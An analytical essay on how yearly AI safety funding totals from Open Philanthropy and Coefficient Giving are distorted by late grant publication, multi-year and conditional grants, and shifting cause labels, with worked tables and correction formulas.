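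The skewed distribution also means that the funder could publish the "vast majority" of its grants, as it promises, and still leave out a large share of the money. Omitting one of the 47 rows for 2022 would keep 98% of the rows but could remove anywhere from 0.04% to 20% of that year's money. The missing $160 million grant to Resolution is a larger omission. If the funder adds it to the AI fund with a 2026 date, the total for 2026 so far will rise from $240.6 million to $400.6 million, and the grant will make up 40% of it.

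## How much of the apparent fall in 2024 was late publication

In October 2024, Open Philanthropy's public grants list appeared to show that the funder had cut its spending on technical AI safety research, excluding evaluations, by more than four fifths in two years. Publication lag, the delay before a grant reaches the list, contributed to this apparent fall. Figures that the funder released later suggest that most of the fall was real, but that the list exaggerated it.

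### The count of October 2024

An outside analyst made this finding after spending a few hours going through the grants database. The analyst separated policy grants from the rest, then sorted the rest by subject, such as evaluations, field-building or interpretability (the study of how models work internally). The analyst classified most grants from their names alone and warned that the classification contained errors.

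The technical grants listed for 2024 came to $28 million. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI models can do, made up 68% of that, mostly because of one call for proposals on benchmarks for large language models. Excluding evaluations and benchmarks, technical grants fell 82.6%, from $62.1 million in 2022 to a projected $10.8 million in 2024.

The projection seems to come from scaling ten months of grants up to twelve. The 32% of the $28 million that didn't go to evaluations is about $9.0 million, which scales to $10.8 million. That allows for grants Open Philanthropy would make in November and December, but not for grants it had already made but not yet listed.

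An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the website was missing some grants approved in 2024, so $28 million was a "modest" underestimate and not directly comparable with the totals for 2022 and 2023.

The two also disagreed about leaving out evaluations. The analyst worried that evaluations would reveal when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them. The employee agreed that evaluations don't offer new ways to make AI safer, but argued that clear evidence of what models can do might persuade people to work harder on safeguards. Evaluations were two thirds of the money, so the headline number depends heavily on whether they are counted.

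### How much of the fall remains

In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) that the funder had committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research projects in the whole of 2024. About $25 million went to benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence.

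The October list therefore included about 56% of the year's eventual total. If Open Philanthropy made its awards evenly through the year, it had approved about $42 million by the end of October but had not yet listed a third of that, which is more than "modest" suggests.

Berger's figures also allow a rough correction of the fall, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| Comparison | 2022 | 2024 | Fall |
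|---|---|---|---|
| Without evaluations, as projected in October 2024 | 62.1 | 10.8 | 83% |
| Without evaluations, using Berger's total | 62.1 | 16 to 25 | 60% to 74% |
| With evaluations, using Berger's total | at least 62.1 | about 50 | at least 19% |

The middle row gives a range because it is uncertain how much of the $50 million went to evaluations. If the agent benchmarks were the only evaluations in that total, $25 million remains for everything else. If evaluations kept the 68% share they had in October, $16 million remains.

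The correction removes between $5 million and $14 million of the projected $51.3 million fall. Late publication thus explains roughly a tenth to a quarter of the apparent fall, and possibly less, because a busy November and December would have had the same effect. The true fall could be smaller still, because Berger's total covers "research projects" and may leave out some field-building grants that the analyst counted.

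Open Philanthropy staff described a real shortfall. Berger called the 2024 rate of spending "too slow" and blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Favaloro, who took over the funder's technical AI safety grants in late 2024, said a shortage of grantmakers had held the work back, but also that the funder had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding.

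Starting from 2022 makes the fall look steeper. That year's two largest entries for technical work were $14.5 million for alignment projects and $10.7 million for Redwood Research. If the analyst counted both, they make up 41% of the 2022 figure of $62.1 million. Without them, that figure would be about $37 million, and the fall would be between a third and just over half.

### Four totals for 2024

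The technical grants are only part of the funder's work on AI, and wider totals for 2024 are much higher. A January 2025 count in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants for 2024 at $63.6 million. This is 12% below the $72.3 million listed under the AI label for 2022, but well above the roughly $46 million for 2023. The wider total had therefore recovered much of its earlier fall, even though the list was incomplete.

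The highest figure for 2024 is $168 million in commitments, which the funder, Coefficient Giving, reported in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026).

| Total for 2024 | Date of figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $28 million | October 2024 | Listed technical grants, without policy |
| $63.6 million | January 2025 | Listed AI safety grants |
| About $50 million | March 2025 | Commitments to technical research projects |
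| $168 million | September 2026 | Commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |

The first and last rows measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean the October list was missing five sixths of the money. The $168 million includes field-building, much of which the old database filed under a label other than AI, and security work, such as protecting AI models from theft. It also counts commitments whether or not the funder ever published them.

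The list and the funder's total may also cover different donors. Berger wrote that the old database generally left out grants funded by donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors provided about 15% of what Open Philanthropy raised or directed across all causes in 2024. If the $168 million includes such grants, part of the gap between the list and the total will never close.

It is unclear whether the $168 million includes AI governance and policy. In its post, Coefficient Giving describes the total as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", which suggests that it doesn't. But subtracting Berger's $50 million leaves $118 million, which is a lot for security and field-building alone. Coefficient Giving also cites a $68 million renewal for Epoch, which tracks trends in AI, as an example of its growing support. The total may therefore include some governance work.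 It doesn't include biosecurity, which has a separate figure of $30 million for 2024 in the same post.

On the same basis, commitments rose to $351 million in 2025, more than double the 2024 figure. The funder expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and in August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals are the best evidence of growth since 2024, because they count commitments in every year and don't depend on when the funder updates its website. But they start in 2024, so they don't show how far spending fell from its 2022 peak.

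### The same mistake with 2025 data

A year after the October 2024 count, late publication distorted a broader series. In *Historical EA funding data*, Rubens (2025) added up grants associated with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, using sources including the grants lists of Open Philanthropy, GiveWell and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In the first version, Rubens concluded that this funding had declined steadily since 2022.

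A reader then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. The funder later reported committing $351 million to AI and $65 million to biosecurity that year. Half of that total is about $208 million, which is enough to make a rise in spending look like a fall.

Rubens also had to estimate the rest of 2025 for funders whose data stopped partway through the year. GiveWell's list looked complete through June, so Rubens doubled the first-half total to get about $195 million. Another reader pointed out that GiveWell itself expected to grant $350 million, and Rubens's estimate was 44% below that. Doubling works only if the list is complete for the first half and the funder gives at the same rate in the second, and at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

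Rubens raised the GiveWell estimate, added two funders, and replaced the Open Philanthropy figures for 2024 and 2025 with estimates that included unpublished grants. The new chart did not show the decline, and Rubens withdrew some of the original conclusions.

Correcting for unpublished grants introduced the opposite bias, which Rubens acknowledged by calling the new figures hard to compare with earlier years. If a funder gives $100 million every year but publishes only $85 million of it, a series that switches from published grants to all grants shows a false 18% increase. A series should include estimates of unpublished giving for every year or for none.

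### Measuring revisions with dated snapshots

Snapshots of the same list on different dates show how much it changes. Manifund published an earlier edition of its funder digest in July 2026, and the table below compares that edition's figures with the October ones. The two funds are the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund.

| What the lists showed | July 2026 | October 2026 |
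|---|---|---|
| AI fund, grants dated 2025 | 184 | 189 |
| Both funds, grants dated 2025 | 226 | 232 |
| Both funds, money dated 2025 | $400 million | $409 million |
| AI fund, grants dated 2026 | 46 | 75 |

The AI fund's count for 2025 rose by 2.7% in about three months, although the year had ended more than six months before the July reading. Unless the funder moved the additional grants from another category, they were back-dated entries that took over half a year to appear. This delay is longer than the funder's usual few months, but it affected only a handful of grants.

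The total for grants dated 2025 rose by about $9 million overall, even though the Opportunities Fund's total for that year fell by $12 million in late September. Other changes must therefore have added about $21 million, so comparing only the two overall totals would understate how much the funder had revised its records.

The 29 additional grants for 2026 are harder to interpret, because some were new in those months and others were late entries. But the 2026 list was clearly far from complete. By mid-October, the two funds together listed $286.9 million for the year so far, less than the funder said it had committed in August alone. During the first half of October, Manifund saw only one more 2026 grant added across both lists.

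### Correcting an incomplete year

A compiler who has enough old snapshots can correct for publication lag. The method is to divide the listed total by the share that the funder has normally published by that point:

estimated total = listed total ÷ c(m)

Here c(m) is the share of a period's eventual total that is listed m months after the period ends. If a list showed $40 million for a past year three months after that year ended, and the total later settled at $50 million, c(3) is 80%. Averaging over several past years gives a more reliable share. Insurers use a similar method to estimate claims for accidents that nobody has reported yet.

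Correcting each quarter separately is better than correcting the year as a whole, because a grant from January has had much longer to appear than one from November. In an invented example, a compiler reads a funder's list on 31 December and knows from earlier years what share of each quarter's grant money is usually published by then. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Quarter of award | Months since quarter ended | Listed | Share normally published | Estimated total |
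|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 9 | 19 | 95% | 20 |
| April–June | 6 | 16 | 80% | 20 |
| July–September | 3 | 12 | 50% | 24 |
| October–December | 0 | 3 | 10% | 30 |
| Whole year | – | 50 | – | 94 |

The list shows grantmaking falling from $19 million a quarter to $3 million during 2024, while the corrected figures rise from $20 million to $30 million. Correcting the whole year at once would give too low a total, because more of the money was granted late in the year and little of that had reached the list. If giving had been even, about 59% of the year's grants would have been listed, and dividing the $50 million listed by 59% gives only $85 million.

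The estimate for the last quarter is also the least certain. Dividing by 10% multiplies every error by ten, so one more $1 million grant on the list would raise the estimate by $10 million. It is usually safer to leave such a recent quarter off a chart, or to show it with a wide range.

Comparing the July and October snapshots shows that at most 97% of the AI fund's 2025 grants, by number, had been published by July, about seven months after the year ended. The true share is lower if more 2025 grants appear after October. Two snapshots of a single year are too few to establish a full publication schedule, but they suggest that a yearly total read the following summer needs only a small correction for late publication.

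The 56% from 2024 is a different kind of share because it compares the grants listed as of October with commitments for the whole year. It therefore reflects publication lag, two months of grants still to come, and any grants the funder never published. Dividing another year's October total by 56% would be reasonable only if all three were similar that year.

The correction fails when the missing grants are much larger than the listed ones. Manifund identifies three grants that were missing from the public list in autumn 2026: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Together they about equal the $240.6 million the AI fund had listed for 2026. If the compiler assumed that 80% of the money was already on the list, the corrected total would be $301 million, but adding the three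 missing grants gives more than $480 million. The compiler should therefore add known grants of this size individually and apply the correction only to the rest.

Some grants are never published. The formula is based on earlier versions of the list, so it predicts what the list will eventually show, not everything the funder gave. Estimating total giving requires a second correction for unpublished grants, using a figure from the funder for the same kind of work. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 isn't comparable enough to the $324.3 million in its AI fund, because the fund also covers governance and policy.

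Publication delays can also shift when a funder changes how it publishes grants. Under Open Philanthropy's earlier process, communications staff drafted a page for each grant, the staff member who had investigated the grant reviewed it, and sometimes the recipient checked it too. The funder has since dropped most of these pages and split up its database, so delays measured in 2022 or 2023 may be a poor guide to delays in 2026. Anyone compiling the time series needs snapshots from after these changes, ideally saved on the same day each month.

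## Multi-year and conditional grants

Even when a grants list is complete, its award-year totals can mislead, because some of the largest grants pay for several years of work. Three early Open Philanthropy grants of this kind total $97 million, about 44% of the roughly $218 million listed under its AI label up to 2021:

- Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million in March 2017 for OpenAI, then a nonprofit research lab, at $10 million a year for three years.
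- Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* dates a $55 million grant to January 2019. The grant launched the center, a think tank known as CSET, and covered five years. Open Philanthropy explained its size partly by the long commitment that a new center needs.
- Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives $11,955,246 over five years for the center, a research group known as CHAI, with an award date of January 2021. Open Philanthropy gives the same amount and term, and both pages note that the amount changed in April 2024. Older accounts put the grant at about $11 million.

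Open Philanthropy filed its grants to OpenAI and CSET under its work on potential risks from advanced AI, though whether they belong in an AI safety series depends on how AI safety is defined.

### The same money under two rules

The table spreads each grant in equal yearly shares, starting with the calendar year of the award. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
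|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Award-year total | 30 | 0 | 55 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's share | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CSET's share | – | – | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | – | – |
| CHAI's share | – | – | – | – | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Spread total | 10 | 10 | 21 | 11 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Both totals peak in 2019, the award-year total at $55 million and the spread total at $21 million. The spread total peaks then because 2019 was the last year of OpenAI's grant and the first year of CSET's. The award-year total is zero in 2018 and 2020, although the recipients had $10 million to spend in 2018 and $11 million in 2020.

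From 2017 to 2021, the award-year total falls by 60%, or about 21% a year, while the spread total rises by 34%, or about 8% a year. From 2017 to 2019, both rise, the award-year total by 35% a year and the spread total by 45%. The award-year total jumps in 2017, whereas the spread total is flat until 2019.

Almost a third of the money falls in 2022 to 2025, where the award-year row is empty. The spread total drops by 82% in 2024 because CSET's five years of funding had ended, which required no decision by Open Philanthropy that year.

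Spreading grants by month is more exact. If OpenAI's three-year grant period began in March 2017, $8.3 million belongs to 2017 and $1.7 million to early 2020. Using the older $11 million figure for CHAI, the spread total for 2021 would be $13.2 million instead of $13.4 million. Both changes are small compared with the effect of choosing between the two rules.

Spreading also delays growth. If every grant lasts T years, the spread total for a year is the average of the last T award-year totals:

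S(t) = [A(t) + A(t−1) + … + A(t−T+1)] ÷ T

Suppose a funder has steadily awarded $90 million a year in three-year grants, then awards $180 million, $360 million and $720 million in the next three years. If each grant is spread evenly over its three years, the totals for those years are $120 million, $210 million and $420 million. Awards double each year, but the spread total grows by 33%, then 75%, then 100%. If awards keep doubling, both series grow at the same rate and the spread total stays at 58% of the award-year total. A spread series is therefore equally slow to reflect increases and cuts in awards.

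### Renewals that overlap

Renewals make it harder to spread grants across years, because a funder often makes the next grant before the previous one has run out. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* reports a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from August 2016, so the January 2021 renewal came about seven months early. The earlier grant adds roughly $1.1 million to each year from 2017 to 2020, which a compiler would miss by loading only grants awarded since 2017. For the first years of a spread series to be right, the list of grants has to start before the series does, by the length of the longest grant.

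CSET is a harder case because it received two more grants before the original one ended. The first, in January 2021, was $8 million with no stated term. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* records the second, $38.92 million over three years, meant to "augment" the original support, which still had more than two years to run. The three grants total $101.9 million.

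One option is to start each grant at its award date and let the grants overlap. Another is to pool the money remaining in 2021 and divide it over the years the recipient expected it to last. CSET reported that its third round of funding would sustain it through 2025. The table compares the two approaches in millions of dollars. The row for overlapping grants counts the $8 million in 2021.

| CSET's support | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
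|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping grants | 11.0 | 11.0 | 24.4 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Pooled from 2021 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 16.0 |

Treating CSET's grants as overlapping makes its support more than double in 2021 and collapse in 2024. Pooling them makes the rise smaller and removes the collapse. Pooling seems closer to how a think tank would budget, but it relies on a statement from the recipient, which most grants lack.

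### Testing the even spread against tax filings

Tax filings offer a partial check. Georgetown's return covers the whole university, so the payer's is more useful. Good Ventures' *Return of Private Foundation* for July 2022 to June 2023 lists $17.89 million paid to Georgetown for CSET. That is 25% below the $24.0 million expected if the grants overlapped and 12% above the $16.0 million expected if they were pooled. One year of payments isn't conclusive, but it favours pooling.

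For CHAI, the even spread is close to the actual payment. Good Ventures paid the center $2,123,236 in the same twelve months, which is about 3% less than a fifth of the older grant amount of $11 million and 11% less than a fifth of the current amount. The older amount is the fairer test because the funder revised the grant after that year had ended.

Other grants in the same return were not paid in even installments. The 2022 grant to the Center for AI Safety, about $5.2 million, appears as a single payment of $5.16 million, and the center received a further $4.0 million in the same fiscal year. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology received $6.0 million for research on AI and computing trends, apparently part of the $13.3 million that Open Philanthropy listed for that work in 2022. When payments are front-loaded, spreading a grant's total evenly over its term gives a poor estimate of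 the cash paid each year. It gives a better estimate of the recipient's resources, because an organisation that receives three years of money at once may still budget it over three years.

TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports that OpenAI received the $30 million in three gifts of $10 million from 2017 to 2019, which is exactly an even spread. OpenAI's tax returns are consistent with this but can't confirm it. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* shows total contributions from all donors of $33.2 million, $49.9 million and $33.6 million in those years. OpenAI (2018) welcomed several new donors in February 2018 and said that Reid Hoffman, an existing donor, was giving significantly more, so a change in the total reveals little about any single grant.

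The returns also include a pledge that turns growth into decline if it is counted in a different year. According to OpenAI's *Supplemental Information to Form 990 or 990-EZ*, a donor pledged $20 million in 2017 and paid it in 2018. OpenAI counted the money in 2018 for tax purposes and in 2017 in its financial statements. Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, a copy of the 2018 return, therefore shows revenue of $50.0 million for tax and $30.0 million in the financial statements. Revenue rose by 50% from 2017 to 2018 by the tax figures, but fell by 44% if the pledge is counted in 2017.

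The filing doesn't name the donor who made the pledge. The amount matches the $20 million left on Open Philanthropy's grant after the first instalment, but a single $20 million payment in 2018 would contradict the reported gifts of $10 million a year.

The even spread is a much worse guide to what the nonprofit spent. ProPublica lists its expenses as $28.7 million in 2017, $51.5 million in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, the year of the last instalment. OpenAI had set up a for-profit company by then, and most of the work moved there. Using the even spread to estimate the nonprofit's activity in 2019 would assign it $10 million from Open Philanthropy alone, about three times its total spending that year.

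### Grants with no stated length

Some funders publish a grant's term as a separate field, which makes it easy to spread the amount over the years it covers. Gates Foundation's *Georgetown University* (2026) lists a committed amount of $599,999 and a duration of 13 months for work on government debt. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* gives a 12-month term for a $275,000 grant to CSET, awarded on 26 October 2024. If the term began that day, about $50,000 belongs to 2024 and the other $225,000 to 2025.

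The public record gives no term for most of Open Philanthropy's grants since mid-2025. Treating these as one-year grants by default would create false growth at the point where the published terms stop.

Suppose a funder awards $90 million every year in three-year grants. A compiler who spreads each grant evenly over its length records $90 million a year, with $30 million from each of the last three years' awards. If the funder then stops publishing grant lengths and the compiler counts new grants in full, the next total is $150 million, because $60 million from the previous two years' awards is added to the $90 million in new ones. The total falls to $120 million a year later and then returns to $90 million. The chart shows a 67% jump followed by a decline, even though the funder's giving never changed.

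Recipients sometimes announce a grant's term when the funder does not. If neither does, a better default is the typical length of earlier grants, weighted by amount, since large grants often last longer than small ones. The compiler should also calculate the series with a shorter and a longer default, and state how much of each year's total depends on assumed terms. If that share is large, it is safer to publish totals by award year.

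### The $160 million Resolution grant

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Resolution describes a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". The July 2026 announcement does not give the grant's duration, and the grant was still missing from the public list in November.

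Coefficient Giving reports two other large grants with stated terms, more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. The table assumes that all three grants date to 2026 and that Resolution's lasts three years. Its amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Grant | Full amount | Base only | Spread, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | 108 | 53.3 |
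| Redwood Research | over 70 | over 70 | over 35 |
| Epoch AI | 68 | 68 | 22.7 |
| Together | over 298 | over 246 | over 111 |

The same three decisions add about $298 million, $246 million or $111 million to a 2026 total, depending on how they are counted. Resolution accounts for most of the difference, and its annual figure when spread over the grant's term is also the least reliable. That figure would be $80 million with a two-year term and $40 million with a four-year term. With a three-year term that began in July, only $26.7 million would belong to 2026, or $18 million without the conditional part.

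An even spread probably also puts too much money in the early years. Resolution is still hiring, and it can earn the conditional money only as it grows. If the base lasts three years and the $52 million is split evenly between the second and third, the yearly amounts are $36 million, $62 million and $62 million.

Compilers must also decide whether to count the conditional $52 million in an award-year total. Counting all or none of it treats the outcome as certain. A compiler who assigns probability p to Resolution receiving the money could instead count 108 + 52p million dollars, which is $134 million at even odds. But outsiders have little basis for choosing p, and the condition may not be all-or-nothing, since the need for computing power is a matter of degree.

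The most transparent solution is to put the base in the main series and show the $52 million as a separate, hatched part of the bar. If Resolution later meets the conditions, the compiler can fill in the hatched part of the 2026 bar, which keeps the money in the year of the decision. A series that follows accounting rules would instead count the money in the year Resolution met the conditions.

Whether the conditional $52 million is counted affects even the fund's total. Adding only Resolution's base to the grants that the Navigating Transformative AI Fund had listed for 2026 by October would put the 2026 total about 7% above 2025's, while adding the whole grant would put it 24% above. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as $160 million approved, so its own commitment totals probably include the conditional part. The base also contains a small regranting budget, which a compiler would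 count twice if the organisations that receive it appear elsewhere in the series.

Epoch's renewal shows why grants should be compared by term as well as amount. Coefficient Giving describes the $68 million, three-year renewal as more than double its support over the previous four years. The earlier support was therefore less than $34 million, or under $8.5 million a year, compared with $22.7 million a year under the renewal. The new yearly rate is at least about 2.7 times the old one, which is consistent with the funder's statement that Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

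### Choosing a rule for the question

Award-year totals are useful for studying a funder's decisions, but they are a weaker guide to how generous the funder has become, because longer grant terms also raise them. A funder that replaces yearly grants of $10 million with one three-year grant of $30 million triples its total in the first year without giving the recipient any more to spend each year. Longer terms could explain part of the rise in Coefficient Giving's commitments in 2026, but nobody can measure how much without knowing the terms of most grants.

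The spread total is better for questions about the field's resources, but it depends on assumptions about grant terms and renewals. Different assumptions give 2024 figures ranging from $7.6 million to $16.0 million for the same three CSET grants.

Payments are the right measure for questions about cash, including how quickly a funder pays the grants it has promised. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures recorded $369.4 million in grants and paid out $320.9 million. Its unpaid grants rose from $141.3 million to $188.2 million over the same period, which explains nearly all of the difference.

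Cash and commitments can move in opposite directions. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* shows that the foundation's total expenses fell by 11% in the year to June 2024, from $423.4 million to $377.2 million, while its charitable disbursements rose by 12%, from $337.7 million to $377.4 million. Both measures cover every cause that Good Ventures supports, and the expenses include taxes and running costs, so they don't measure AI safety funding precisely. But a compiler who used expenses for one year and disbursements for the other could report either growth or decline, depending on which measure was used for which year.

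## Which grants count as AI safety

A yearly total also depends on which grants go into it. Most compilers rely on the funder's cause labels because they can filter a list in minutes instead of spending days reading hundreds of grant descriptions. But a label mainly identifies the team or fund that made the grant and is only a rough guide to the work the grant paid for.

Open Philanthropy made two gifts to the RAND Corporation, a large US policy research organisation, for its president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. It filed the $14 million gift under biosecurity because the head of its biosecurity work had recommended it, and the $6 million gift under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" because it came from the AI governance team. The labels reflect what each team hoped the money would fund rather than a restriction on it, but they aren't arbitrary, because Matheny did put the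 $14 million into biosecurity and the $6 million into RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center.

Anyone who relies on labels will therefore leave out some grants that belong in the total and include others that arguably don't.

### Grants the AI label leaves out

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in AI alignment. Open Philanthropy made three grants for the programme, all with the AI label. The first, in 2023, was $223,569 to Conjecture, the company hosting it. The second was $146,165 through the nonprofit AI Safety Support, and the third was £100,000 ($127,350 by Open Philanthropy's conversion).

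The next two grants to the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) did not carry an AI label, though it was still training alignment engineers. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2024)* lists $318,272 from July 2024 under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", and Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* lists $1,037,061 from January 2025 under the same label. A search by AI label would show ARENA's funding falling from about $497,000 in 2023 to nothing, when it had in fact roughly doubled by 2025.

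Many other training and field-building grants have the capacity-building label:

- $2,344,072 for two fellowship programmes on AI risk and a conference on technical AI governance, in Longterm Wiki's *ERA*
- $739,105 from Open Philanthropy for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research centre
- $5,000 for an updated review of AI safety research agendas, in Longterm Wiki's *Arb Research — Shallow Review of AI Safety Research*

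Open Philanthropy defines capacity-building for AI as bringing new people into work on AI risks, supporting those already there and contributing to public discussion. It is reasonable to count such grants, because research needs researchers and ARENA exists to supply them. It is also reasonable to exclude them, because a course produces no research itself and some of its graduates will take other jobs. The choice depends on whether the series is meant to measure support for the field or spending on research. Almost any definition would include the $5,000 review, because it is a study of AI safety research.

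Even grants for AI safety research can appear under categories without "AI" in their names. Open Philanthropy listed two grants to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research, one under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and the other, for $885,000, under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

Forecasting causes a similar problem on a smaller scale. Open Philanthropy listed a $100,000 contract with the forecasting platform Metaculus, titled "AI Forecasting Tournament", under "Forecasting", but listed a $532,400 grant for Metaculus's "Forecasting Tournaments" under AI. It also listed under AI the $1,071,000 it gave the Forecasting Research Initiative to assemble a panel of experts on dangerous AI capabilities. This funding could count as AI safety because the forecasts could help people prepare for dangerous systems, although predicting a capability doesn't by itself make it safer. The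 $11.25 million that Metaculus received in three grants to develop its platform is harder to include, because the platform hosts questions on many subjects.

The 2025 grants to ARENA and ERA, the $6.65 million for FAR.AI's field-building, and the $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact total about $35.6 million. If none of them is in the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list, adding them would raise the fund's 2025 total of $324.3 million by 11%.

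### Disputed grants under the AI label

The best-known disputed case is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. The grant was general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, and Open Philanthropy noted that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on "advancing the state of the art" in AI. On that basis, much of the money paid for building more capable AI.

The argument for counting the OpenAI grant as AI safety funding is that Open Philanthropy was mainly buying influence over safety. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee the lab's safety and governance work with another director. Open Philanthropy wrote that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the work the money would fund. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding safety research specifically, and Open Philanthropy proposed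 the broader arrangement in response.

People who think OpenAI made AI more dangerous may object to counting the grant to OpenAI as safety funding. A spending series can't settle that objection because it concerns the grant's effects, and many undisputed safety grants may also have failed or backfired. A compiler who classifies grants by the funder's purpose would count the grant, while one who classifies them by the recipient's work would count only the part OpenAI spent on safety, a figure nobody has published.

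The same question arises for policy work, such as that of the Georgetown think tank CSET. CSET studies emerging technologies in general, but Open Philanthropy expected it to start with AI and security. Open Philanthropy feared that security officials focused too much on technological superiority and too little on accidents and arms races, and hoped that better advice would change this. If grants are classified by purpose, the grants to CSET therefore also count as AI safety.

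The argument that CSET works on too many technologies has weakened over time. When the Hewlett Foundation supported the center in 2024, it described the center as focused on AI. But the topics it listed included the future of work, military uses of AI and geopolitical competition. These are AI policy topics, and much AI policy work has little to do with preventing catastrophic accidents or misuse. CSET therefore fits better in a series on AI policy than in one on AI safety.

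RAND's $6 million is the hardest of the three to classify by purpose, because the funder left the purpose to Matheny. There are decent reasons to count it. Open Philanthropy knew Matheny well, having backed CSET in large part because Matheny led it. The AI governance team recommended the RAND gift, and the money went to a center whose work includes technology policy. But an earlier gift shows the risk of counting it. According to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, Matheny divided $10.5 million from October 2023 among several projects, including a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school and a research center on China. That gift also has the AI label and equals about 23% of the roughly $46 million counted under that label for 2023.

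The disputed grants are large enough to change the funding trend. The grant to OpenAI and the three to CSET total $131.9 million, about 60% of the roughly $218 million under the AI label up to 2021. Excluding them lowers the average for 2015 to 2021 from about $31 million a year to $12 million. The 2022 total of $72.3 million is 2.3 times the higher average and nearly six times the lower one, so a stricter definition makes the early field look much smaller and its later growth much faster.

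### Correcting a labelled total

Three quantities are enough to correct for both kinds of error:

- L is the total amount of money under the label.
- p is the share of that money that belongs in the series.
- r is the share of all relevant money that has the label.

The labelled money that belongs is L × p. Since this is only the fraction r of all relevant money, the true total is

T = L × p ÷ r

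In information retrieval, p is called "precision" and r is called "recall". Here both are shares of money rather than of the number of grants, so misclassifying one $30 million grant matters as much as misclassifying 300 grants of $100,000 each.

Suppose the labelled total doubles from $100 million to $200 million while p stays at 0.9, but r falls from 0.9 to 0.6 because the funder moves training grants to another label. The true total then triples, from 100 × 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = $100 million to 200 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = $300 million.

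In general, the growth between two years is

T₂ ÷ T₁ = (L₂ ÷ L₁) × (p₂ ÷ p₁) × (r₁ ÷ r₂)

As with incomplete coverage, p and r cancel out of the growth rate if they stay the same every year, so a compiler who only wants to measure growth can use an inaccurate label.

FAR.AI's grants show the effect of changing r. In 2024 the organisation's alignment research projects received $2.4 million under the AI label. Under the capacity-building label, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists $1.8 million for field-building and $1.7 million for a shared office, and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)* lists another $2.16 million. In 2025 more of the money was under the AI label. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* lists $28,675,000 under the AI fund, compared with $6.65 million for field-building under the capacity-building label. The table totals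 these grants in millions of dollars, counting each in full in its award year.

| FAR.AI's grants | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI label or fund | 2.40 | 28.68 |
| Capacity-building label | 5.66 | 6.65 |
| Total | 8.06 | 35.33 |
| Share with the AI label (r) | 30% | 81% |

FAR.AI's funding grew twelvefold in a year if we count grants by label, but a little over fourfold if we count all of these grants. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the invented example because r rose.

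The same correction applies to the 65% yearly growth in the funder's whole AI total from 2022 to 2025. If r rose from 0.7 to 0.9 over those years and p didn't change, the true rate was about 52%. For the true rate to match the 41% for the wider categories, r would have to have risen from about 0.57 to 0.9. Nobody has measured r, so these values are guesses, but they show how much the estimated growth rate depends on it.

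### When the funder changes its labels

A label can also change without any change in the work. The team that Open Philanthropy called Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building was previously called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", and in November 2025 its work was split again, between two funds. A series that follows only one of these names starts or stops when the name changes.

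New programmes have the same effect. Tereick (2024), in *New Grantmaking Program*, announced that forecasting, previously handled by the AI governance team, had become a separate focus area. Open Philanthropy also seems to have relabelled some old grants. The $100,000 AI forecasting contract is labelled "Forecasting" in its grants list, but Open Philanthropy's description of the contract still places it under AI risk. If Open Philanthropy did relabel the contract, the change lowered the AI total for a year that had already ended.

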